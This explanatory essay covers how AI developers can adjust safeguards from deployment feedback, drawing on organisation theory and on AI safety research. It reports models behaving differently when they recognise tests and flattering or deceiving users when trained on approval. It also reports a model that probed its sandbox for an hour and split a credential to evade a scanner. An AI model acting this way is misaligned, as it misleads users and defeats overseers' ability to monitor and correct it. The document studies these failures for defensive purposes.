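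The longest likely delay matters more than the average. An engineer may usually answer an alert in five minutes but take two hours on a public holiday. Staff can measure the longest delay by triggering false emergencies at inconvenient times. These exercises should include a failure of the automatic stop, because OpenAI lost most of its time to such a failure in September.

### Why companies delay

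A company with a written trigger, the authority to act on it and a working stop button may still hesitate to restrict a model. Doing so can damage the company's reputation, reduce its revenue and expose it to claims from customers whose products stop working. O'Brien and colleagues expected these problems to grow as more businesses came to depend on AI models. They suggest refunds, replacement models and clear contract terms. They also mention that shipping companies pool money to cover large losses. AI developers could use a similar fund to compensate a member that has to withdraw a model, as long as it didn't reward careless members for causing the problem.

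Competition makes companies more likely to hesitate before withdrawing a model. A company that withdraws its model bears the cost, and a rival that ignores the same danger can take its customers. A company may also doubt that withdrawal will achieve much if an openly available model will soon have the same abilities.

OpenAI said the security work after the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI later said it had to decide on its September halt without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in describing its pauses as sacrifices, but the cost is plausible, and it did halt the work. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said it made the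 decision independently of any security incidents.

OpenAI now proposes shared standards that would require companies to show their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The companies could raise that level as confidence in safety methods grew. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, because competitors would face the same requirement. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the standards.

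The companies would also need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A rival could therefore appear to stay below an agreed limit while its model became more dangerous, and a company that had paused would have no way to tell.

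## What contingency theory says about adjusting to feedback

A developer that changes its safeguards in response to live behaviour also has to decide who reads the flags, who may change a rule and how many others have to agree. Contingency theorists asked similar questions about factories and engineering firms. Their theory is that the best structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances, or contingencies, such as its production technology or how fast its market changes. *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory* (Van de Ven and Drazin, 1984) describes the theory as a reaction to earlier management writers, who had prescribed the same principles for every organisation.

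### Three founding studies

In *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) studied how electronics firms, 20 of them according to The Independent, coped with new technology and new markets. Many had grown up in Scotland during the war and had to find civilian customers afterwards. Burns, the lead researcher, preferred loosely structured interviews, which often became two-way conversations, according to Poggi's memoir *Tom Burns* (2003). He also observed everyday details, such as who sat with whom in the cafeteria.

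Burns and Stalker found two opposite ways of managing a firm:

| | Mechanistic | Organic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each job has precise duties and methods | People keep redefining their jobs as they work together |
| Knowledge | Only the top managers have the full picture | Anyone may know most about the problem at hand |
| Communication | Mostly instructions, passed down the ranks | Mostly information and advice, across ranks and departments |
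| Authority | Depends on rank | Moves to whoever knows most |
| Suitable conditions | Stable | Changing |

Neither mechanistic nor organic management is better everywhere, and a firm can use both at once. Organic management makes people anxious because they don't know where their duties end, so many managers want clearer rules. Mechanistic management is simple and cheap, but it handles unexpected faults badly. One design engineer told the researchers that once he had handed a design to production, any fault reported back seemed like an annoyance caused by whoever reported it. An AI developer could have the same problem if the team that trains a model treats flags from live use as the monitoring team's business.

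Burns and Stalker held that top managers had to judge how fast conditions were changing and design a structure to suit. But a firm could judge this correctly and still fail to change. Poggi explains that younger employees often had the technical knowledge an electronics firm needed, and rewarding them threatened senior staff. Burns and Stalker's study offers many such explanations, but interviews at 20 firms can't show how much a suitable structure improves results.

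Joan Woodward, an industrial sociologist, compared about 100 manufacturers in south-east England. She worked from a research unit that a technical college in Essex had set up in 1953, according to Sewell and Phillips's *Introduction* to a book in her honour (2010). Her team recorded how many levels of management each firm had and how many workers each supervisor oversaw. She then grouped the firms by production technology: single items or small batches, mass production, and continuous processes such as oil refining.

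The number of management levels rose from the first group to the last. Supervisors oversaw the most workers in mass production and fewer in the other two, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Joan Woodward*. *Technology and organization* (2010) reports that firms whose organisation suited their technology did better on economic measures. In *Technology and Span of Control*, Collins and Hull (1986) called the pattern for supervisors "widely replicated" and re-examined it in 95 New Jersey factories. They began with the idea that the pattern might come from how much the work varied from task to task, in which case the type of production would matter only indirectly.

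A single organisation can also use several technologies at once. *Technology*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of British Rail, which overhauled preserved steam locomotives one at a time alongside its more standardised work, so no single structure could suit all of its work.

In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) used questionnaires and interviews to study departments within ten American companies, six in plastics, two in packaged food and two in containers. They measured differentiation, meaning how far departments differed in goals, time horizons and formality. In plastics, for example, researchers might plan years ahead while production managers worried about the week's output. They also measured integration, meaning how well the departments worked together.

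The plastics firms faced the most uncertainty, and the most successful of them had both high differentiation and high integration. The two usually conflict, because people with different aims find it harder to agree. The successful firms used particular people or departments to resolve these conflicts, and their influence came from their knowledge, not their formal rank. The successful container firm had a more stable market, so it needed less differentiation and could leave coordination to its ordinary hierarchy. However, there were only two firms each in food and containers, so any difference between them could have had many other causes.

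This research suggests that developers keep the team that looks for faults separate from the team that improves the product, and give someone who understands both the authority to settle disputes. If the two teams thought alike, they might miss the same faults.

### Donaldson's cycle

The founding studies mostly compared organisations at one time. Lex Donaldson, an organisation theorist, proposed a model in the 1980s of how an organisation moves from one structure to another. He called it structural adaptation to regain fit, and it works as follows:

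1. The organisation has a structure that fits its circumstances, and it performs well.
2. Its circumstances change, often because success has made it larger or taken it into new markets.
3. The old structure remains, so the organisation is now in misfit.
4. Misfit lowers performance.
5. When performance falls below what managers consider satisfactory, they restructure.
6. The new structure restores fit, performance recovers, and growth may start the cycle again.

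Misfit begins in step 3, but managers don't restructure until step 5, after results have become poor. If something else keeps results good, such as a booming market, a firm can have the wrong structure for years without its managers noticing.

Suppose the coding agent's developer requires a committee that meets monthly to approve every change to a safeguard. This works while the developer updates the model twice a year, but the safeguards fall behind when it starts updating the model every two weeks. Weekly complaints start at 200 and rise by 50 each week. Managers consider anything below 500 satisfactory, so they don't reorganise until six weeks have passed, by which time users have made 1,050 more complaints than they would have at the old rate. The managers could have predicted the problem before complaints rose by comparing the committee's schedule with the new update schedule.

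In Donaldson's model, the performance that drives the cycle is the organisation's own. If the agent harms people who never become customers, the developer's sales may not fall, and nothing in the cycle would prompt the developer to change. A developer that wants feedback to protect outsiders has to include harm to them in its measure of performance.

Klaas points out another limit in *Structural Adaptation to Regain fit*, which is that the model deals with only one mismatch between structure and circumstances. If an organisation has several, the cycle works only if managers can fix each one independently, one after another.

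Suppose a developer has slow approvals and slow manual tests, and 40 serious faults reach users each week. Speeding up only approvals lets through untested changes, raising the number to 55. Speeding up only tests produces more findings than the committee can handle, so urgent ones get lost and the number rises to 45. Doing both would cut it to 10. A developer that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help would reject both and stay at 40. Changing safeguards one at a time helps a developer trace causes, but the developer can miss combinations like this.

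### Technologies that make conflicting demands

Contingency theory assumes that some structure fits each set of circumstances, but Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies no structure fits. He developed the argument from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

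Perrow classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators may be unable to see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait until next week.

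Tightly coupled systems need central control, because staff have to follow a prepared response immediately and without debate, while complex systems need the people nearest the problem to be free to investigate and improvise. A nuclear power station needs both, and Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and that society should abandon the ones that could cause catastrophes.

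Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed after studying what became known as high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technologies with few serious accidents. The researchers spent long periods observing air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers.

On the carriers, they found that the structure changed with the situation. In routine work, orders followed rank. When many aircraft were taking off and landing, decisions moved to the people with the most relevant experience, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations. Constant training gave the crew a shared understanding of the task, so people could act separately without working against each other. The crews also studied small errors and near misses, because waiting to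 learn from disasters would have been too dangerous. The change in structure is close to Burns and Stalker's observation that a firm can use both forms of management.

The Berkeley research is good evidence that people can combine central rules with local judgement. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's main claim, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Other organisations may have used similar methods and still had accidents. The carriers also had years to practise with aircraft and equipment that changed slowly, and the navy paid for far more training and spare capacity than most companies would.

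A developer can borrow part of the approach by deciding before launch what will trigger an emergency stop, and then leaving the investigation after a stop to the people who know the system best. The two demands are then met at different times, but this works only if stopping the system also stops the harm.

### How well the theory stands up

Many early studies never tested whether fit improves performance. They showed that organisations with different technologies tended to have different structures, and assumed that those with unsuitable structures had failed or would fail. Van de Ven and Drazin call this the selection approach. It would be sound only if such organisations disappeared quickly, but organisations in fast-changing conditions may always be partway through adapting.

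Researchers who did measure performance got mixed results. Van de Ven and Drazin describe three direct tests:

- Mohr studied 144 work groups in local health departments. He expected strict supervision to work best for routine tasks and democratic supervision for varied ones. He found no such effect, and the style of supervision mattered more than its match with the work.
- Pennings studied 40 branches of a brokerage firm and found that matching structure to uncertainty had little bearing on effectiveness.
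- Tushman compared about 40 research projects and found some support for fit. But in the successful projects, a changing environment went with more centralised communication, the opposite of what he had predicted.

Claudia Schoonhoven argued in 1981 that part of the problem was vague wording. Theorists wrote that a structure was "appropriate" to its circumstances without saying what mathematical relationship they meant. A common test scores performance, P, from a circumstance, C, and a feature of structure, S:

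P = a + b₁C + b₂S + b₃CS.

The last term represents fit. One more unit of S changes performance by b₂ + b₃C, so its effect can only rise or fall in a straight line as C increases. If a committee helps at moderate uncertainty but does harm at both extremes, the test may miss this pattern. If the test finds no effect of fit, then, it may be because fit doesn't matter or because the researcher chose the wrong equation.

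Van de Ven and Drazin replied that researchers should look at the whole pattern. They invent an example of eight work groups, each assessed on whether six features of its structure fit its circumstances. The four groups that perform well each have four features that fit, and the four that perform poorly each have two. The number of fitting features therefore separates the good performers from the poor ones perfectly, but four of the six features seem to make no difference when tested one by one.

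Their alternative is to describe an ideal pattern for each kind of circumstance and measure how far a group is from it:

distance = √[Σ(ideal score − actual score)²].

Suppose very uncertain work calls for a score of 5 for employees' freedom to decide and 1 for standard procedures. A group that scores 2 and 5 is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the ideal. In a preliminary test on 230 cases, Van de Ven and Drazin found no significant effects when they examined features separately, but greater distance from the ideal was associated with lower performance (a correlation of −0.25). This modestly supports the theory, since distance accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance.

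In 1972 John Child raised a different objection, arguing that circumstances don't dictate structure because the people in charge have choices. They can enter or leave markets, decide what level of performance is good enough, and keep a structure that protects their own power if the firm can afford it. Donaldson's cycle is partly a reply to this. Managers can tolerate misfit, but they will have to act if it makes results bad enough. That reply is convincing for a firm with strong competitors, but less so for one with large reserves or one whose managers can lower the standard when results disappoint. Child's argument also shows that a developer can restore fit without reorganising, for example by limiting the agent to users whom its present staff can monitor properly.

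Several structures may work equally well in the same circumstances, which theorists call equifinality. This is a further difficulty for the theory, because it would predict nothing if every structure worked. Van de Ven and Drazin think the choice is limited to structures whose parts are consistent with one another. For example, a developer could rely on a central safety team with detailed rules, or on trained engineers in every product team. Either might work, but detailed central rules with nobody in charge of applying them would not.

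The evidence that organisations vary with their circumstances is stronger than the evidence that a better match between the two improves results. A developer can use the theory to find likely problems, but has to check its own results to see whether a new structure helps.

### How financial firms adapted to AI

McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, used contingency theory to study how British financial firms manage the risks of AI. He interviewed one person from each of nine firms between June and August 2023. Contingency theory led him to expect that firms would manage risk differently because their uses of AI and circumstances differed. He combined it with institutional theory, in which organisations become alike because regulators make the same demands of them and because they copy one another when unsure what to do.

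One firm did not use AI. Four others, which McGee calls Maintainers, did not change their risk management. Three of these used AI to improve the predictions of existing investment models, which they were already testing and letting people override. The fourth used AI to automate office processes and had already adapted to an earlier kind of automation. All four said their methods would be strained if AI systems had more autonomy or dealt with clients.

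The remaining four firms, the Adaptors, used AI for new kinds of work, such as client analysis and automated financial advice. They reorganised human oversight around these uses, trained the people responsible, and made plans for system failures. Some also audited more often or formed teams of AI developers and risk specialists. The Adaptors kept much of what they already had, including their methods for handling data.

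The split fits contingency theory, since firms changed their risk management when AI changed their work. Human oversight in both groups also fits institutional theory, although firms may have adopted it simply because it was useful. The Adaptors developed their methods gradually as they added uses and encountered new risks. One participant said the firm would customise its framework "when we actually come to that point". This pattern resembles Donaldson's cycle, in which change follows experience.

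But McGee's study is better evidence of how firms responded to AI than of whether they responded well, because he did not measure whether the Adaptors had fewer failures than they would have had otherwise. The early research on fit has the same gap. None of the nine people worked in an organisational risk team, and some may have avoided sensitive subjects.

### What adjustment by feedback assumes

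These studies and arguments imply four conditions for adjustment by feedback to work. Whether AI systems meet them is a separate question.

To adjust to its circumstances, a firm has to be able to observe them. The managers Burns and Stalker studied had to judge how quickly conditions were changing before they could choose a structure. A firm that sees only its sales may notice a problem without learning its cause. If it guesses the cause wrongly, it can restructure and still have a structure that doesn't suit its circumstances.

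**The circumstances change more slowly than the organisation.** Suppose they change every T weeks and the organisation needs L weeks to notice and restructure. If L is less than T, the structure fits for a fraction 1 − L/T of the time. An organisation that takes six weeks to respond has a structure that fits 77% of the time if circumstances change every 26 weeks, but only 25% of the time if they change every eight weeks. If they change every six weeks or less, the structure never fits, because circumstances have changed again by the time the organisation has restructured.

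**The circumstances don't react to being measured.** Van de Ven and Drazin compare fit to the way sun, rain and soil combine to produce a crop. A farmer can measure rainfall without affecting the rain. People, however, may act differently when they know they are being checked. For example, restaurant staff may clean the kitchen only for an announced inspection. The feedback then reflects only the kitchen's condition during inspections, and the owner could wrongly conclude that it needs fewer inspections.

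Donaldson's cycle assumes that early errors are survivable, because it needs a period of poor performance before anything changes. A firm can usually survive a bad year and reorganise, but it can't correct an error that destroys it. Studies of existing firms can understate this risk because they leave out the firms that made fatal errors. The developer's users also have to be able to recover from the first error, so safeguards against permanent harm come first.

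## Whether feedback works when the system changes its behaviour

AI systems can fail to meet the conditions for adjustment by feedback in different ways. A model with fixed weights may react to signs that somebody is testing or watching it. A model retrained on users' reactions may learn to produce those reactions instead of doing good work. An agent that saves notes and scripts may change between observations without any retraining.

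### Models that react to being tested

OpenAI researchers found a case where models behaved worse when they recognised a test, the opposite of what most people would expect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

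In 57% to 84% of test attempts, the models' written reasoning included the claim that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. But their success seemed to depend more on what they took the test to be about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it to be about resisting instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they treated the warning as the attacker's trick.

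A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is. The size of the error also varies. With gaps like those in the study, a model that scores 60% in the test might respect warnings 70% or 97% of the time in real use. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test is still useful for comparing models. It gives a poor estimate of how often a particular model will misbehave. The study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately.

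Test recognition can also grow without anyone training for it. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI (Schoen et al.) examined a part of OpenAI o3's training that came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. Over that period, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that somebody was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started to write this everywhere. The study also found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

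Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. For example, a model told not to use code for its calculations considered using it anyway, then reasoned that somebody might inspect the conversation. During o3's training, metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests, including one where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

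Metagaming appears to be rare in live use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. In work on Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues found it in 0.12% of production traffic but in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests. This is a strong reason to prefer live evidence to purpose-built tests.

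However, these figures count only what models write down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which makes the same comparison for a language model called Beam, warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In one of the o3 tests, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave the metagaming out of its written reasoning.

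Live evidence can mislead if a model behaves better when it believes somebody is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works where data retention is sensitive and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. Suppose the coding agent misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 sessions when it expects a record and 1 in 1,000 when it doesn't. Of the partners' 200,000 weekly sessions, 80,000 have zero retention, so the developer can't read them. Each week it would miss about 80 cases in those sessions and see about one in the rest.

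Routine use is also weak evidence of how a model will behave when the stakes are high. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that models probably do not yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that safety testers worry about. A model could therefore reasonably suspect that any such task is a test, however realistic the files and tools look, and it could carry that suspicion into real use. The first time a partner asks the coding agent to repair a hospital's live database, the agent may mistake the request for a test and act on a wrong guess about what the testers want.

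### Training on approval

Retraining a model on live feedback gives it an incentive to influence that feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how strong this effect can be, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then retrained the model to produce more of what the users liked, and repeated this until approval stopped rising. The conversations drew on 128,000 starting situations of four main kinds.

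| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style conversation wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience soon after trying it | Leave out the risks |
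| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Training on approval also made it worse in Google's Gemma 2, another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who would. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background, such as signs of gullibility. It encouraged these users' harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

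Averages hide this kind of harm. Suppose the coding agent learns from ratings to tell inexperienced users that its code has passed tests it never ran. If it does this in half of its sessions with 2% of the million public users, the overall rate is 1%, and a reviewer who reads 200 random sessions will find about two cases, which could easily pass for scattered mistakes. The developer can detect the pattern more easily by counting cases per user, provided that a monitor can recognise the behaviour. Each user has 20 sessions a week, so about 19,900 users would have five or more sessions with false claims in a week, compared with about one user if the same number of cases were spread at random over everyone's sessions.

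Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, up to 75% of the data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to deceive people in another way, nudging them away from booking by, for example, raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The nudges remained in the training data because the filter detected them less easily than the lies.

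The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers concede that the advice experiment was unrealistic because the simulated users so reliably enjoyed the harmful choice. The models were also small by current standards. The experiments are better evidence that a model trained on approval can learn to target people than of how often commercial models do so. Still, OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed that training on ratings from real users can make a widely used model more flattering.

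The same problem arises when a developer trains against its own monitors. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to catch it planning something it shouldn't. If a grader (software that scores the model's work during training) also reads that reasoning and penalises bad plans, the model can raise its score by dropping the plans or by no longer writing them down. OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express reported, therefore recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning. A grader may then reward an answer whose reasoning would have revealed cheating, but that risk is worth accepting as long as a separate monitor reads the reasoning and nobody trains the model to satisfy that monitor.

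Keeping the two apart is hard in practice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in live use into new tests, then improve models until they pass. Suppose the coding agent misbehaves 1,000 times a week and the monitor recognises half of the cases. The developer retrains the agent, which removes 90% of the cases the monitor would recognise but none of the others. The developer sees flags fall by 90%, from 500 to 50, but misbehaviour has fallen by only 45%, from 1,000 cases to 550, and the monitor now catches one case in eleven. To notice this, the developer needs evidence that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions, such as a random sample of sessions that people read.

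### When each correction changes the next measurement

Safeguards can also change how the people around a system behave, which changes the data the developer will use to adjust those safeguards. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of this effect for predictive models. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

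Let θ be the setting that the developer chooses, D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once that setting is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) the loss, or cost of error, on a piece of data Z. A developer that keeps retraining follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The developer collects data under the current setting, finds the setting that would have worked best on those data, adopts it and repeats the process. The process is at a stable point when the setting that would have worked best is the one already in use.

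Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is how strongly the data react, meaning the largest shift in the data that one unit of change in the setting can cause. β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the setting or the data change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Retraining is sure to settle if

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If ε is larger, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining can fail to converge.

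In a simple case from the paper, the data always equal 1 + εθ, where θ is the setting, and the loss is the squared difference between that value and the setting. β and γ are then equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The best setting for the current data is the one that matches them, so each new setting is 1 plus ε times the last. For the coding agent, θ could be a score for how strict the malware rule is. Attackers disguise their requests more heavily when the rule is stricter, which makes an even stricter rule seem the best choice.

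| Round | Setting when ε = 0.5 | Setting when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With ε at 0.5, the corrections halve each time and the setting approaches 2, the value that retraining leaves unchanged (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). With ε at 1.2, each correction is 20% larger than the last and the setting grows without limit. Developers rarely know ε, but they can compare the sizes of successive corrections. If the corrections keep growing, more retraining on the same kind of data is likely to make things worse.

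Corrections can also alternate between two settings without ever settling. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the setting is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining switches between settings of 1 and 0 forever, with the largest possible error each time. A setting of one half would cut the squared error by three quarters. Attackers with two methods could cause the same pattern by always switching to the one the developer has stopped guarding against.

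A setting can also be stable without being the best one available. Suppose a forecaster chooses a setting θ and predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 50% + θ, but the forecast influences the coin, which lands heads with probability 60% + 0.3θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 64%, which matches the coin's resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 75% would be too high, since the coin would then land heads only 67.5% of the time, but it would give a lower average squared error (0.225 instead of 0.230) because it would make the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't reach this setting because it treats the data as fixed in each round.

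The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best settings stay close together when the data react weakly and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the stable point can be the worst setting available. If ε is also below γ/β, retraining still settles, so it can reliably lead the developer to that worst point.

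The coding agent's appeals could work this way. The developer gives an amount of staff time, a, between 0 and 1, to appeals from users whose sessions it wrongly blocked. Users appeal less when fewer appeals get an answer, so the number of appeals, z, is 0.8a. The benefit of answering is za and the cost of staff is a²/2. For any observed z, the net benefit is highest when a = z, so each month the developer cuts staff time to match the appeals it received. Staff time falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and continues towards zero. Every cut looks correct on that month's data. But since z depends on a, the true net benefit is 0.8a² − 0.5a² = 0.3a², which was highest at the start. The developer also loses its main way of learning about false positives.

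A developer can't see such a mistake in the data it collects at a stable point. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. To escape, the developer has to try a very different setting and keep it long enough for people to react. It could restore full staffing for a random group of users and wait several months, since people who have given up on appeals won't start again in the first week.

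Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given setting produces the same distribution of data whenever the developer uses it. This assumption holds reasonably well for a model with fixed weights and a steady population of users, but it fails for an agent that rewrites its own tools, because the agent may behave differently under the same safeguard a month later.

### Systems that alter themselves

For an agent that accumulates notes and scripts, more users cannot make up for a short trial. Suppose the coding agent's clean-up script starts to delete useful files only once the agent has 20 weeks of notes. A 15-week partner stage would miss this fault, whether it had 10,000 users or 10 million, because no agent in it would have accumulated enough notes. The sessions counted in the rule of three would also come from many different versions of the agent, none of which had been used for long.

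The developer can get some warning from its staff's agents, because the staff started first. If they began ten weeks before the partners, their agents will reach 20 weeks when the partners' agents are ten weeks old. Engineers should therefore inspect the oldest agents first and replay recent tasks to them, with the agents' saved notes and scripts in place. However, the staff's projects are tidy and may never trigger the fault.

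Unlike a firm in a changing market, the developer can also decide how fast its circumstances change. If the developer needs two weeks to notice and correct a problem, and the agent rewrites its scripts every week, the correction always arrives too late for the version that caused the problem. If the agent may adopt new scripts only every 26 weeks, the safeguards match the agent about 92% of the time. Users would then lose much of the benefit of an agent that learns their habits, so the developer might allow harmless changes at any time and slow down only the risky ones, though it would have to decide beforehand which are risky.

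American medical regulation already has a procedure for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change to a device normally needs another review. This is awkward for makers who want to keep retraining their software. A law passed in December 2022 lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new submission.

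The FDA's guidance of December 2024 for devices that use AI asks for three parts in each plan:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make, including whether they will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with the performance it must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

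For example, a plan for software that finds strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would name the test images, require the retrained software to find at least as many strokes as before, and keep the old version in use if it found fewer. The plan could not allow the maker to turn the software into a tool for finding tumours, because every change has to stay within the device's intended use. Any change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules.

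Under this arrangement, the maker learns from live use which scanners cause trouble and retrains the system accordingly, but only within limits the FDA has approved. Because the FDA approves those limits before any changes are made, the arrangement also answers the main objection to systems that alter themselves, which is that nobody checks the changes.

A similar plan for the coding agent could look like this:

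| Change the agent makes to itself | Allowed? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Saves notes about a project's layout and the user's preferences | Yes | Notes expire after eight weeks unless the user renews them |
| Writes a script that only reads or formats files | Yes | The script runs first on a copy of the project, and conventional software compares the files before and after |
| Extends an old script to delete or overwrite files | Only after review | A person approves the new version, and the system keeps the old one |
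| Changes its own permissions, monitoring or copies of deleted files | Never | The operating system blocks it |

The developer has to enforce the table with software that the agent cannot edit. The agent could reinterpret a note telling it to follow the plan, just as it could reinterpret the note that a user dislikes requests for permission.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Stroke-detection software has one job, and doctors can tell whether its answers are right. A general coding agent has no complete list of tasks, so a new script can pass every test in the plan and still do harm in a situation nobody included. The FDA's procedure also assumes that software doesn't recognise when it is being tested. A plan for an agent should therefore restrict what the changed agent can access, and rely less on proof that it will behave well.

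### The dispute over learning from deployment

Developers who release in stages argue that they have no better way to learn. OpenAI expects to learn lessons from each system that apply to the next. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt, which a laboratory can't provide. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The model for long-running tasks that OpenAI withdrew from internal use is a good example, because few people had access to it when its faults were discovered.

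Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing that model but warned that developers who only patch each symptom are "sitting on a time bomb". He accepts that repeated release and correction can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. The model had spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox to post a result online. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. Engineers can close the gap in the sandbox and improve the scanner, but neither repair changes the model's readiness to get round restrictions that stop it finishing a task.

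His strongest support comes from OpenAI's report that earlier models were less persistent, failed to find weaknesses in the sandbox and gave up. They stayed inside partly because they lacked the ability to escape, so their record was no evidence of how a model with that ability would behave. A developer that counted only escapes would have seen good results for several generations and then a sudden failure.

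We can check his objection by counting attempted escapes as well as successful ones. A patch reduces successful escapes, while fixing the underlying problem should also reduce attempts. OpenAI's results are mixed. After it had strengthened the long-running model and its safeguards, a different model in training still reached the internet in September. But GPT-6 Astra did not try to break into surrounding systems in tests where its predecessor often had. That looks like progress on the underlying problem, unless Astra recognised that it was being tested.

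In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes a more general argument. He argues that if developers get the aims of the first system capable of killing everyone wrong, nobody will be left to correct it, so they have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can train and test only under conditions where failure is survivable, and whatever they learn must still hold when the system is far more capable and has a real chance to do damage. He expects many problems to appear only then. For example, a system may cooperate with its developers while it is too weak to resist them, and stop when it no longer needs to. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he points out that engineers normally solve hard problems by failing many times first.

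Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but not that they can learn nothing useful before it, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can study weaker systems, build small models that fail in the ways they fear, and test whether their methods catch the failure. Christiano thinks the larger difficulty is institutional. Nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system, and nobody can prove which early failures are the right ones to learn from.

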